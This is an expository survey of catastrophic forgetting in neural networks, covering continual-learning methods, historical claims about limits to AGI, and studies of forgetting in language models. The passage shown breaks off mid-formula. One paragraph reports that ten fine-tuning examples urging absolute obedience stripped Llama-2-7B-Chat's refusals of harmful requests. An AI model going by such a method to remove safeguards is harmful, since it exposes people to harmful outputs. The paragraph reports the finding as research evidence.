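Distillation needs neither stored nor generated examples of old tasks. Learning without Forgetting, a method by Li and Hoiem, saves a copy of the network before training on the new task begins. It runs the new task's inputs through the copy and records the probability the copy assigns to each of the old answers. The network then learns the new task while also learning to reproduce those probabilities. If the old task was telling 0 from 1, a picture of a 2 can help preserve that ability, because the copy's uncertain response to the 2 still contains some information about how the network distinguished the other two digits.

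Distillation only works if the new inputs resemble the old ones. When van de Ven and Tolias told the network which task it faced, distillation scored 99.6% on ordinary digits. On digits with rearranged pixels, it scored 69.8%, below the 81.8% for a network with no protection against forgetting.

### Separate capacity

The surest way to protect old weights is to stop training them. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, train one network, or column, on the first task and then freeze it. For each further task they add a new column, which also receives the outputs of the earlier ones. Layer i of column k computes

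hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = f(Wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ₖ₎ Uᵢ⁽ᵏʲ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾)

W holds the column's own weights, U holds the weights on connections from earlier columns, and f sets negative values to zero. Training changes only the new column's W and U, and the old columns receive no input from the new one, so their performance on earlier tasks does not change.

The new column can still benefit from what the old ones learned. Rusu's team measured this by comparing the new column's average score during training with that of a fresh network. On Atari games, networks with two columns averaged 132% of the fresh network's score. Fine-tuning the whole first network did about as well (133%) but would have destroyed the first skill. Networks with four columns averaged 141%. The medians were much lower, at 112% for two columns and 116% for four, so a few games account for much of the average gain.

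However, the model grows with every task, even though the team found that the network used only a fraction of the added capacity. Masks avoid this growth by dividing up a network of fixed size. One method switches off a different random set of hidden units for each task. Another, PackNet, removes the weights a task doesn't need, freezes the rest and reuses the removed ones for the next task. In a comparison on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, PackNet scored 56.0% and EWC 45.1%. But a fixed network eventually runs out of free weights, and both masks and columns require someone to specify the current task.

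### Hidden task identity

Van de Ven and Tolias distinguished three scenarios by what a network must work out for itself when tested. They illustrated the scenarios with a network that learns the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

In task-incremental learning, the network knows which pair an image comes from and only has to choose between two digits. In domain-incremental learning it doesn't know the pair, but has to give only the position within it, which here amounts to telling even digits from odd. In class-incremental learning it has to name the digit, out of all ten. These were the average accuracies after all five pairs:

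| Method | Pair known | Even or odd | Name the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Distillation on new inputs | 99.6% | 71.5% | 23.9% |
| Generative replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| Training on all data so far | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

A network that recognises the last two digits perfectly and none of the other eight scores 20%. EWC looks almost perfect in the first column of results and useless in the last, although the images and training order are the same.

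This happens because 1 and 7 never appear in the same task, so training never requires the network to distinguish them. While it trains on 8 and 9, no other digit is the right answer, so it can lower its loss by making all the older digits less likely. It may still be able to distinguish a 0 from a 1, as Farquhar and Gal point out, but given a 1, it outputs a digit it learned more recently. A test that allows only 0 and 1 as answers cannot reveal this mistake. Replay corrects the mistake by putting old and new digits in the same batch.

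Farquhar and Gal argued that the standard tests had hidden this weakness. They proposed five conditions for a fair test: later tasks should resemble earlier ones, all tasks should share the same outputs, the tester should not tell the network which task it faces, the network should not retrain freely on old tasks, and there should be more than two tasks. No penalty method had yet done well under all five. The rearranged-digit test, which EWC became known for doing well on, breaks the first condition. It is like randomly rewiring every sensor on a Mars rover whenever the terrain changes. In real use, new situations look confusingly like old ones, which leads a network to give confident wrong answers.

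Penalties do not always fail when the task is hidden. Ritter and colleagues split the digits into two halves, a test on which earlier researchers had reported just over 50% for EWC, and did significantly better with a much stronger penalty. But that test has only two tasks, and van de Ven and Tolias had also searched a wide range of penalty strengths. In practice, the task may often be known. A freight company, for example, knows whether it is asking for a customs declaration or a cost report. But it could then use a separate model for each job, and would need continual learning only if learning one job helped with another.

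### A simple baseline

Prabhu's team questioned how much specialised methods learn from the data they don't store. Their system, GDumb, keeps a fixed number of examples, balanced between the classes. When a new class arrives and the memory is full, it deletes a random example from the largest class. When asked for a prediction, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples, so it learns nothing from the rest of the stream.

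GDumb nevertheless beat most of the methods designed for the problem. With 500 stored digits it scored 91.9%, against 87.9% for the best competitor. With 1,000 stored photographs in ten classes it scored 61.3%, against 49.3%. The competitors had the same amount of memory and had also trained on the rest of the stream, but that extra training seems to have helped them very little. Some of the gap on photographs may instead come from GDumb's use of CutMix, a technique that pastes pieces of training images together to get more out of a small set.

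GDumb did worse than other methods in some tests. When 100 classes arrived in 20 groups and the other methods could go over each group repeatedly, GDumb averaged 45.2%, while a method called BiC reached 63.8%. In another test, where the system was told the task, simple replay from a small memory beat GDumb by 68.5% to 60.3%. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) objects that GDumb is not a valid continual-learning strategy because it retrains from scratch instead of adapting. That is true, but the methods GDumb beat still did worse than retraining from scratch. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) later reported a related weakness in continual learning, where features computed from raw pixels by a fixed random rule worked better than features that networks had learned from a stream.

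### What is still in use

Replay has lasted best, and developers of language models use it when they continue training on new text. Distillation is still used in methods such as the self-distillation tested on Qwen3-8B. Adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while the main model stays frozen, follow the same principle as progressive networks but add far fewer weights per task. Someone still has to choose the right adapter, but a company that trained one for a specific task, such as processing customs forms, usually knows when to load it.

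EWC is now mainly a research tool. Van de Ven notes that a large proportion of continual-learning studies still include it as a baseline. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reduces the computation EWC needs by replacing the Fisher values with squared gradients that common training programs already keep, and it gets slightly better results. Its experiments cover only the case in which the network is given the task's identity, because EWC performs poorly in the other two scenarios.

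## What researchers concluded about the limits of deep learning before 2020

By 2019 researchers had run experiments on forgetting for thirty years and found several partial remedies, but they disagreed about how much the problem mattered. Their conclusions fall into three claims that are easy to confuse.

The factual claim is that ordinary training on a sequence of tasks makes networks forget earlier ones. The persistence claim is that larger networks and datasets will not remove this forgetting. The limit claim is that, without a solution, deep learning cannot produce general or broadly useful AI. Someone could accept the factual claim but expect forgetting to fade as networks grew, or accept the persistence claim but expect developers to build useful AI without ever training it sequentially.

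### The factual claim

At first, some researchers expected forgetting to be mild. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that when a network learns a new task, the effects of the many small weight changes on old tasks might mostly cancel out. That would mean the positive and negative terms in ∇A · ∇B roughly balance. The experiments of 1989 and 1990 showed that they often don't. In 2013, two groups, led by Srivastava and Goodfellow, found that the newer deep networks forgot too.

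*Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) found that methods designed to prevent forgetting did significantly worse than a network trained on all the data together, and concluded that forgetting "is not solved".

Language models had the same weakness. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019), Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues at DeepMind tested the best language-understanding models of the time. The models needed many training examples from each new domain, overfitted to the quirks of particular datasets, and were "prone to catastrophic forgetting". These results are evidence about the models of early 2019, but they don't show that larger models would have the same problem.

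### The persistence claim

The claim that forgetting would persist in larger networks is harder to attribute to anyone. Kirkpatrick and colleagues came close when they wrote that researchers widely thought forgetting was "an inevitable feature of connectionist models" (neural networks). Their public account of the work also said people considered it "one of the fundamental limitations of neural networks". If forgetting is inevitable in every network, it is inevitable in large ones. But neither passage mentions size, and Kirkpatrick's team was reporting a common opinion in order to dispute it.

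*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) observes that nearly all the remedies researchers built were specific to continual learning, as if forgetting were intrinsic to training sequentially by gradient descent. The paper examines whether forgetting is instead partly a side effect of poor internal representations. If so, a network that learned better representations for some other reason might also forget less.

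The best argument for the persistence claim was that networks that forget usually have enough capacity, as the success of mixed training shows, so adding more doesn't address the cause. For example, suppose each weight in the two-weight network becomes a hundred weights that all receive the same input. Training on A brings each group of weights to a total of 0.5, and training on B brings the first group's total down to 0. The answer to A falls from 1 to 0.5, as before, although the network is a hundred times larger.

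This argument has a gap because the extra weights in the example do not change how the two tasks overlap, whereas a larger network with hidden layers might represent the tasks differently. Kirkpatrick's team noted that a network with more weights than it needs probably has a solution to task B close to its solution to task A. They used this to justify EWC, which searches near the old solution. It also suggests that size alone might help, since a smaller change to the weights could do less damage. Ratcliff found that extra hidden units did not prevent forgetting, but he used tiny networks, so his result could not show what would happen in networks millions of times larger.

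### Forgetting as an obstacle to general AI

Several teams described forgetting as a limit on progress in AI. In 2016, Rusu and colleagues called learning complex sequences of tasks, with transfer between them and without forgetting, "a key obstacle to achieving human-level intelligence". Kirkpatrick's team wrote that the lack of algorithms for continual learning "remains a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence" (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, at Facebook, wrote in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) that "one major obstacle towards AI" was models' poor ability to solve new problems faster and without forgetting what they knew.

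Kirkpatrick's team gave the fullest argument that a general agent has to learn tasks one after another and remember how to do the ones it isn't practising. They reasoned that such an agent has to learn many tasks, and that in the real world nobody labels them, they can switch without warning, and one may not come up again for a long time.

None of these statements means that AGI is impossible until networks stop forgetting, since people may find a way around an obstacle. All three papers also proposed a remedy, which gave the researchers a reason to stress how important the problem was.

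Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) were milder in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, calling forgetting "a significant challenge for the development of AI" but adding that EWC allows networks "to support continual learning at large scale". That was generous to EWC, whose hardest test was ten Atari games, on which it performed worse than ten separate networks. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and Dharshan Kumaran also co-wrote the EWC paper, so the same people called the problem a key barrier in one place and a challenge that was yielding to research in another.

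*Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (Parisi, Kemker and colleagues, 2018), a widely used review, focused on robots and other agents that learn as they act. It called forgetting "a major drawback" of the best deep networks and lifelong learning "crucial" for systems that interact with the real world. This claimed limit concerns agents that must keep learning, and it leaves open what a system trained entirely in advance could do.

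### Accumulating knowledge

The strongest predictions came from Zhiyuan Chen and Bing Liu, whose claims grew stronger over time. In their 2016 textbook, *Lifelong Machine Learning*, they wrote that a system that cannot accumulate knowledge "will probably never be truly intelligent". In the preface to the 2018 second edition, they wrote that without this ability, achieving AGI "is unlikely". In an April 2019 conference talk, *Lifelong Learning and Continuous Knowledge Learning in Chatbots*, Liu said that a system without lifelong learning "will never achieve" human-level intelligence.

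Continual learning was meant to do more than prevent forgetting. Chen and Liu trace lifelong learning to work by Thrun and Mitchell in 1995, and Mark Ring studied continual learning in reinforcement learning at about the same time. In the definition that grew out of Thrun and Mitchell's work, a learner that has learned N tasks uses its stored knowledge to help it learn task N + 1, then adds what it has learned to the store. Chen and Liu complained that deep-learning research on forgetting had done little to help networks use old knowledge to learn new tasks better.

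Chen and Liu used film reviews to illustrate why a learner needs old knowledge. A program might need 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews before it can tell them apart reliably. A person needs no examples because they have spent years learning how people praise things and complain about them. But someone who knows no Arabic would most probably fail to write a classifier by hand from 2,000 labelled Arabic reviews. Chen and Liu concluded that a learner needs a lot of knowledge from many different domains.

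I would accept that conclusion, but it doesn't require the learner to acquire the knowledge one task at a time. A model that got it all from a single pretraining run would be equally well prepared for the film reviews. Chen and Liu argued separately that the learner should continue learning afterwards because the world keeps changing.

### Learning after deployment

Liu (2020), in *Learning on the Job*, extended the argument to systems already in use. Even models trained with continual learning methods usually stopped learning once engineers deployed them. Liu wanted agents to find new tasks for themselves, gather their own training data, and learn the tasks without interrupting their work. Citing unnamed studies, Liu wrote that people learn about 70% of what they know on the job and only 10% through formal training. These figures look too round to be very reliable.

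One example was a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar black patch on the road. If the cars ahead drive over it safely, the car can infer that the patch is harmless, save pictures of it, and learn to recognise such patches. Another was a chatbot whose user mentions eating a cheeseburger at McDonald's. The chatbot saves this fact in a knowledge base, outside any network's weights, and can later tell someone else that McDonald's sells cheeseburgers. So in Liu's version of the limit claim, learning doesn't have to change the weights.

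DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had a similar concern. Its *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) announced a four-year programme called Lifelong Learning Machines. The programme's manager, Hava Siegelmann, argued that programmers cannot anticipate every situation a system will meet. To prepare a system for a new situation, engineers had to take it out of service and retrain it with more data, which she called "just not scalable". She was objecting to repeated retraining, which is different from predicting that larger networks would keep forgetting.

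However, Siegelmann wanted "a new computing paradigm". According to the Computing Community Consortium's (2017) summary of the call for proposals, existing systems "have no ability to learn from data input during execution time". Half of the programme was to develop systems that keep learning, along with ways to monitor them, limit how far they can adapt, and intervene. The other half was to study how living things learn. DARPA (2019) reported that Siegelmann's main objective was a system that becomes more expert as it works, stays within safety limits, and applies old skills to new situations "without forgetting previous learning".

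DARPA's examples included driverless vehicles, cybersecurity and logistics planning, so the limit it described was about reliability in an unpredictable world. A system could fail DARPA's standard and still be very useful in an office, where mistakes are usually easier to catch and correct than on a road.

### What Marcus criticised

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) lists ten problems with the technique, but catastrophic forgetting isn't one of them. The closest is that deep learning "presumes a largely stable world". Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, expected it to work better on Go, whose rules never change, than on politics or economics. As a warning, he cited Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches. It did well at first but missed the peak of the 2013 season.

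This is a different problem from forgetting, because a model can become out of date without losing anything it learned if nobody updates it. Marcus's warning is a reason to want continual learning, but it doesn't support the factual or persistence claims.

Marcus argued that deep learning would need other techniques to reach AGI, mainly because networks generalised poorly beyond their training examples. In 1997 experiments, Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. Given 15, or 1111 in binary, a network answered 14, or 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. Adding hidden units and layers did not help. This resembles the persistence claim about forgetting, because Marcus also thought size would not fix the weakness. But the weakness was poor generalisation, so later successes or failures at generalising should not count as evidence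 about forgetting.

### Training on everything at once

Researchers knew that training a network on all tasks mixed together avoids forgetting, because the order of the tasks no longer matters. Kirkpatrick's team noted that single networks had learned several Atari games this way. If a new task arrives later, engineers can add its data to the mix and train again. Many companies do this, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that they often retrain the whole network from scratch, because continuing to train the old network on the combined data often gives disappointing results.

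Retraining takes a lot of computing, in addition to the storage that Kirkpatrick's team objected to. Parisi and colleagues accepted that it "pragmatically addresses" forgetting, but considered it very inefficient and too slow for agents that must learn as they act.

How inefficient it is depends on how often engineers do it. Suppose each task takes one unit of computing to learn, and retraining on k tasks takes k units. Retraining after every new task then costs

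1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2

Retraining on every task so far whenever a new one arrives takes 5,050 units of training for 100 tasks, compared with 100 units for learning each task once. If engineers retrain only after every ten new tasks, the total falls to 550, and training once at the end takes only 100. The objection to retraining is therefore strong for a robot that must learn something new the same day, but weak for a product whose users can wait for the next version.

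Chen and Liu also objected that nobody could label enough examples for every possible task. In 2018 Marcus mentioned, without much enthusiasm, a possible answer that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had both suggested. This was unsupervised learning, which needs no human labels. A network might learn to predict the next frame of a video, for example. Language models similarly learn to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, attempted tasks such as translation and summarisation without any training specific to them, with mixed results. GPT-3, released in 2020, could often pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning.

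DARPA had said in its call for proposals that AI systems could not learn from data they received while running, but GPT-3 did, if only temporarily.

Predicting that forgetting would become unimportant would have required arguing that one broad training run could cover most of what users want, and that temporary learning could cover much of the rest. Knowing that joint training prevents forgetting was not enough, since Kirkpatrick's and Parisi's teams both knew this and still thought continual learning was necessary. Hassabis and colleagues were less worried about forgetting, but they pointed to elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a continual learning method, as the solution.

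### How to score the claims

The factual claim has a straightforward test. Train a network on task A, then on task B by ordinary gradient descent with no old examples or protective penalties, and test it on A again. The share of the old skill that it has lost is

(a₀ − a₁) / (a₀ − c)

where a₀ is its score on A before training on B, a₁ is its score afterwards, and c is the score of a similar network that never trained on A. In Hetherington and Seidenberg's experiment, the number of correct sums fell from 16 to 2.8 after five passes through the new set. If c is about zero, the network had lost roughly 83% of the skill.

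To test the persistence claim, researchers would repeat the experiment with larger networks and more pretraining, training each network until it reached the same score on task B. If the scores differed, a large network might seem to remember task A only because it had barely learned task B.

The limit claim is harder to judge because its supporters worded it differently. Liu's "will never achieve" would be refuted by one human-level system that does not keep learning, but could not be proved by the absence of such a system, however long it lasted. "Key barrier" is vaguer, and the best evidence for it would be a kind of work in which people improve with experience, systems that don't keep learning stall, and giving those systems the ability to keep learning removes the difference.

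| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Would not settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Large losses on A after ordinary training on B | Small losses across many networks and tasks | Replay or a penalty prevents the loss |
| Persistence | Losses stay large as networks and pretraining grow | Losses shrink towards zero, with B learned equally well | Developers stop training on tasks in sequence |
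| Limit, for general AI | Strong systems stall where people learn from experience, and continual learning fixes it | A system that doesn't keep learning matches people across nearly all intellectual work | High scores on short, self-contained tests |
| Limit, for useful AI | Customers abandon otherwise capable systems because they don't improve on the job | Such systems do a wide range of valuable work, including long jobs | Success in one narrow product |

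If an agent with frozen weights that learns by keeping notes became as capable as a person, it would show that general AI does not need the continual learning in the weights that Kirkpatrick's team was trying to achieve. It would not refute Liu, whose chatbot also learned by writing things down.

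## What scale and pretraining did to forgetting

Pretraining avoids the schedule that caused forgetting in the 1989 experiments. Developers shuffle text on a huge range of subjects, so a batch might contain law, chemistry and computer code, and no subject comes last. Switching frequently between subjects prevents forgetting here, as it did in the two-weight network. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, point out that a language model can do well on a task without fine-tuning even though it was probably trained on the relevant examples many steps earlier.

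Pretraining data is not perfectly mixed, because developers often pretrain in stages, with general prose first and more code and mathematics later. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) tested how the order of training data affects language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. Some models spent the first half of training on English, and others spent it on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. All then trained mostly on English. At every size, the models that started on something other than English ended up worse at predicting English text.

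This is closer to loss of plasticity than to forgetting, since the early material made later learning worse. In simple image networks, the effect almost vanished as the networks got wider. Harwani and Zheng's language model experiments don't show whether size helps, because the larger models also got more data. Their remedy was to mix the data more, replacing 30% of the training updates with samples of the later English text from the start. With this change, the billion-weight models learned English better in every combination they tried.

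None of this tests the persistence claim. For that, someone has to take a pretrained model and train it further.

### What current models forget

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models before and after the kinds of further training developers use. The researchers gave each model 12 public tests and counted the questions it got right before the training and wrong afterwards. An average score can hide these losses, because a model that forgets one American president and learns another keeps the same average.

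Guessing complicates the count. If a model either knows the answer or picks one of k options at random, and its accuracy is a, then it got (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting that guessing alone would produce as

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

and subtract it. Take a model that scores 40% both times on questions with four options. It answered 20% of them correctly by luck the first time, and the formula puts 12 percentage points of apparent forgetting down to guessing.

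After this correction, forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made by continuing to pretrain a general model on code or mathematics, forgot a little in most subjects, and the mathematics models forgot more. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, most hurt performance on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it improved mathematics. Larger models usually forgot less, though often only slightly. After heavy training on reasoning examples, however, neither size nor any other factor explained the results well. Models trained on a narrow set of programming problems forgot a lot.

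Some of that loss was a failure to answer in the right form. Harmon and colleagues found code models that put the answer inside a program, or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. Developers may well have mixed general text into the new training, so the results also describe current practice rather than the previous section's test, which allows no old examples.

### Spare capacity

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of model size. They pretrained models of different sizes until all predicted text equally well, then fine-tuned them until all had learned the new material equally well. The larger models forgot less, with or without replay.

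They attribute this to limited capacity. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. Training is most efficient at about 7 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, but developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may use up to 60,000. A model that is nearly full can learn something new only by overwriting something old.

Marek and colleagues pretrained two models with 6 million weights on English and Spanish, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then trained both on more Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on older text. The model pretrained on fewer tokens improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, which the other model could not do.

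Forgetting therefore depends on a model's size relative to how much it has already learned, and a new model can be larger than an old one yet have less spare capacity. But nearly all these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Ramasesh and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer pretraining made image networks forget less. The two results may be compatible if the image networks were still far from their capacity.

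### Opposite results on size

The best-known evidence that scale reduces forgetting comes from those image networks. Ramasesh and colleagues pretrained them on about 14 million labelled pictures, then taught them to sort small photographs into five kinds (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer), and then into five others. They compared the networks at many points during the second task, to allow for differences in how well each had learned it. A network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five kinds, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. In earlier work, a network without pretraining had lost close to 40%, or 20% when it was trained with EWC.

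Larger networks also started out more accurate, which might have explained why they forgot less. To check, the team stopped training some pretrained networks early on the first task, so that they were no better at it than networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot less. Without pretraining, size made no clear difference to forgetting.

The team also measured how much the networks' internal responses to different classes overlapped, with 0 meaning the responses were at right angles. In one network, the overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 without pretraining and 0.466 with it. Among pretrained networks, the overlap fell as size increased. The old argument that extra weights could not help did not account for this. A larger pretrained network represents the tasks with less overlap, and training on one interferes less with the other.

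The combined error on the two tasks fell roughly as a power law, N⁻ᵃ, where N is the number of weights. The exponent a was close to 1 for the small photographs, so a network ten times as large made about a tenth of the errors. For other sets of images, a ranged from 0.31, where ten times the weights halves the error, to 1.53. Because the law combines both tasks' errors, part of the gain may come from better learning rather than less forgetting. Preliminary tests on language models also showed a benefit from scale, but not at this rate.

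Most of these tests gave the network the five classes to choose from, which is the easiest of van de Ven and Tolias's scenarios. But pretraining and size also helped in a harder scenario, where the network had to recognise aquatic mammals after training on dolphins and then on whales, without being told which task it was doing.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained the BLOOMZ family of language models on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline. After each task they tested the models on general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and measured forgetting as the average percentage drop from the original score. Forgetting on the knowledge test, MMLU, rose from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest.

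In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found no consistent effect of model size on forgetting. They trained seven models on legal or medical material mixed with general examples and tested a much wider range of behaviour, including other languages, refusals, citations and long conversations.

| Study | Models | Further training | Forgetting in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmon and colleagues | Almost 30 pairs of language models | Code, mathematics, instructions, reasoning | Usually less, often only slightly |
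| Marek and colleagues | Language models, mostly up to 46 million weights | Spanish, mathematics | Less, with learning held equal |
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Image networks, 5.7 to 86.7 million weights | Five new kinds of photograph | Less: from about 6.5% to under 0.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | BLOOMZ, 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights | Five writing tasks in turn | More: from 9.5% to 18.4% on MMLU |
| Thede and colleagues | Seven language models, 4 to 80 billion weights | Law, medicine | No consistent difference |

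### Reconciling them

Luo's result depends heavily on how one scores forgetting. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The smallest BLOOMZ model started at 27.19%, so it had almost nothing to forget. The largest started at 33.08% and, as Luo and colleagues suggested, had more to lose.

The formula from the previous section allows for this by subtracting c, the score of a model that never learned the task. With c set to 25%, the published scores give the share of each model's above-chance performance that had gone by the end of the fifth task. The reading test also has four options, so the same correction works there:

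| BLOOMZ size | Knowledge, reported forgetting | Knowledge, above-chance score lost | Reading, reported forgetting | Reading, above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 9.5% | all | 18.0% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.7% | all | 24.3% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 14.6% | all | 27.6% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 18.4% | 92% | 26.8% | 66% |

The reported figures average over all five stages and the corrected ones use only the last, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the trend towards more forgetting in larger models disappears in the corrected figures, and it roughly reverses for reading tasks. Forgetting is still severe at every size, which is good evidence for the factual claim in language models of up to 7 billion weights.

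A model's earlier training can matter more than its size. Luo and colleagues also tested LLaMA and Alpaca, two models with 7 billion weights that differ only in that Alpaca had already been trained on 52,000 varied instructions. After the five tasks, LLaMA had lost all of its above-chance score on MMLU, while Alpaca had lost about two-thirds. But instruction tuning does not always prevent this loss. BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, kept little or none of its above-chance MMLU score and lost a larger share of its reading score than BLOOM did.

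How much forgetting researchers find also depends on which abilities they test. After legal training, one of Thede's models, with 80 billion weights, scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU but 16.4% lower on tests in other languages. A study that used only the first test would have reported no forgetting. Thede and colleagues also count any unwelcome drift as forgetting, including shorter answers and fewer bullet points, though a model that writes less may not have lost any ability. The training method had a clearer effect than model size. In one comparison, training models to imitate example answers lowered their scores by an average of 12.7%, while training them on pairs of better and worse answers, with matched data, lowered them by less than 3%.

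Evidence from outside language modeling is just as mixed. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022), Mirzadeh and colleagues found that a network's width has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting. But *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that longer training can cancel the benefit of a larger network.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) covers models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Even without pretraining, the models' forgetting score fell from 0.063 to −0.048 when the part that handles language and action grew from 17 million to 250 million weights. The negative score means that performance on earlier tasks improved slightly. This result comes from only a handful of models, but it conflicts with Ramasesh's finding that size helps only after pretraining.

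*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that large pretrained robot models learned tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning with little forgetting, even without methods designed to prevent it. Pretraining alone was not enough, because forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of several ingredients, including training on the model's own actions.

Forgetting often shrinks as networks and pretraining grow, so the persistence claim was wrong in its strong form. But a model with 80 billion weights can still lose a sixth of its score in one area during ordinary fine-tuning.

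### Lost knowledge or lost access?

Hetherington and Seidenberg showed in 1989 that a network could relearn "forgotten" sums unusually fast. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a stronger version of this in language models. They call it "spurious forgetting" when a model still holds the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

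Researchers pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model briefly on half of the original people and tested it on the other half, where it scored nearly 100%. When they repeated this with the model from the end of training on the new people, it still scored 96%. The two halves had no people in common, so the retraining could not have taught the model those answers, and the facts must have survived in the weights.

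The safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta chatbot, showed a similar pattern. The model resisted 100% of harmful requests at first, but 0% after training on ten examples containing instructions to obey absolutely. Training on ten examples of refusals then brought the rate back to about 99%.

In both experiments someone had to notice the problem and retrain the model. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that a model could recover some old facts without seeing any old data again. They pretrained it on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns and other details came from separate lists, and then trained it only on new people with details from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

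They explained this with a small model of memory. Each fact has a key, the internal pattern that stands for the question:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

The vector μ is common to all the keys, e is specific to one fact, and α says how much the keys have in common. Every question about a hometown has similar wording, for instance, so those keys share a lot. When the model trains on new facts, the internal state h of each old fact changes at a rate of roughly

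dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. It is the same for every old fact, so they all move together. The new hometowns all come from B's list, and the shift makes every answer on that list more likely, including for people in group A. Yet even at the lowest point the small model usually still ranked the right answer first among those on A's list.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step in language models that keeps the size of the internal state fixed. As the common shift grows, it therefore shrinks the part specific to each fact. Eventually this makes the new people hard to tell apart too, so training reverses the shift, and the old facts become readable again. Each old fact also drifts a little in its own direction, and that damage builds up and does not reverse.

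Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from the outputs of the language model trained on invented people. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained, which confirmed that the shift had caused the collapse. They then tried OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with a billion weights. Its old facts recovered after training on invented people, but not after training on real products and their manufacturers. A product's name is a clue to what kind of company makes it, so the common shift kept helping with the new facts and training never reversed it. Removing a single direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts.

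A test score taken right after training can therefore greatly overstate how much knowledge a model has lost. The loss is still harmful, because an assistant that cannot use a fact is no more helpful than one that never knew it. It is also unclear how much of the forgetting in large commercial models is of this kind, since Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model and Zheng and colleagues used invented biographies for their most controlled test.

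### How much old data is enough?

In *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues describe a model with fixed weights as a snapshot of the world at the time of training. A developer can update it by continuing to pretrain it, but has to work out how much old text to mix in with the new.

In most tests, models needed surprisingly little old data to avoid forgetting. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), raised the learning rate again, lowered it gradually, and replayed some of the old text. The resulting model matched one trained from scratch on all the data. Old text made up 5% of the mix for a move from one English collection to another, and 25% for a move from English to German. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting During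 Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), fitted formulas that predict forgetting from the size of the model, the amount of new data and the share of old data. In their fine-tuning experiments, a 1% share of old data was enough to prevent forgetting.

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually has no access to the pretraining data, but the model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave a small Llama model nothing but the marker that opens a document, and it produced plausible pages of the kind it had probably trained on: a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella, some Python. They then taught it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, using the loss

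L = L_new + λ L_replay

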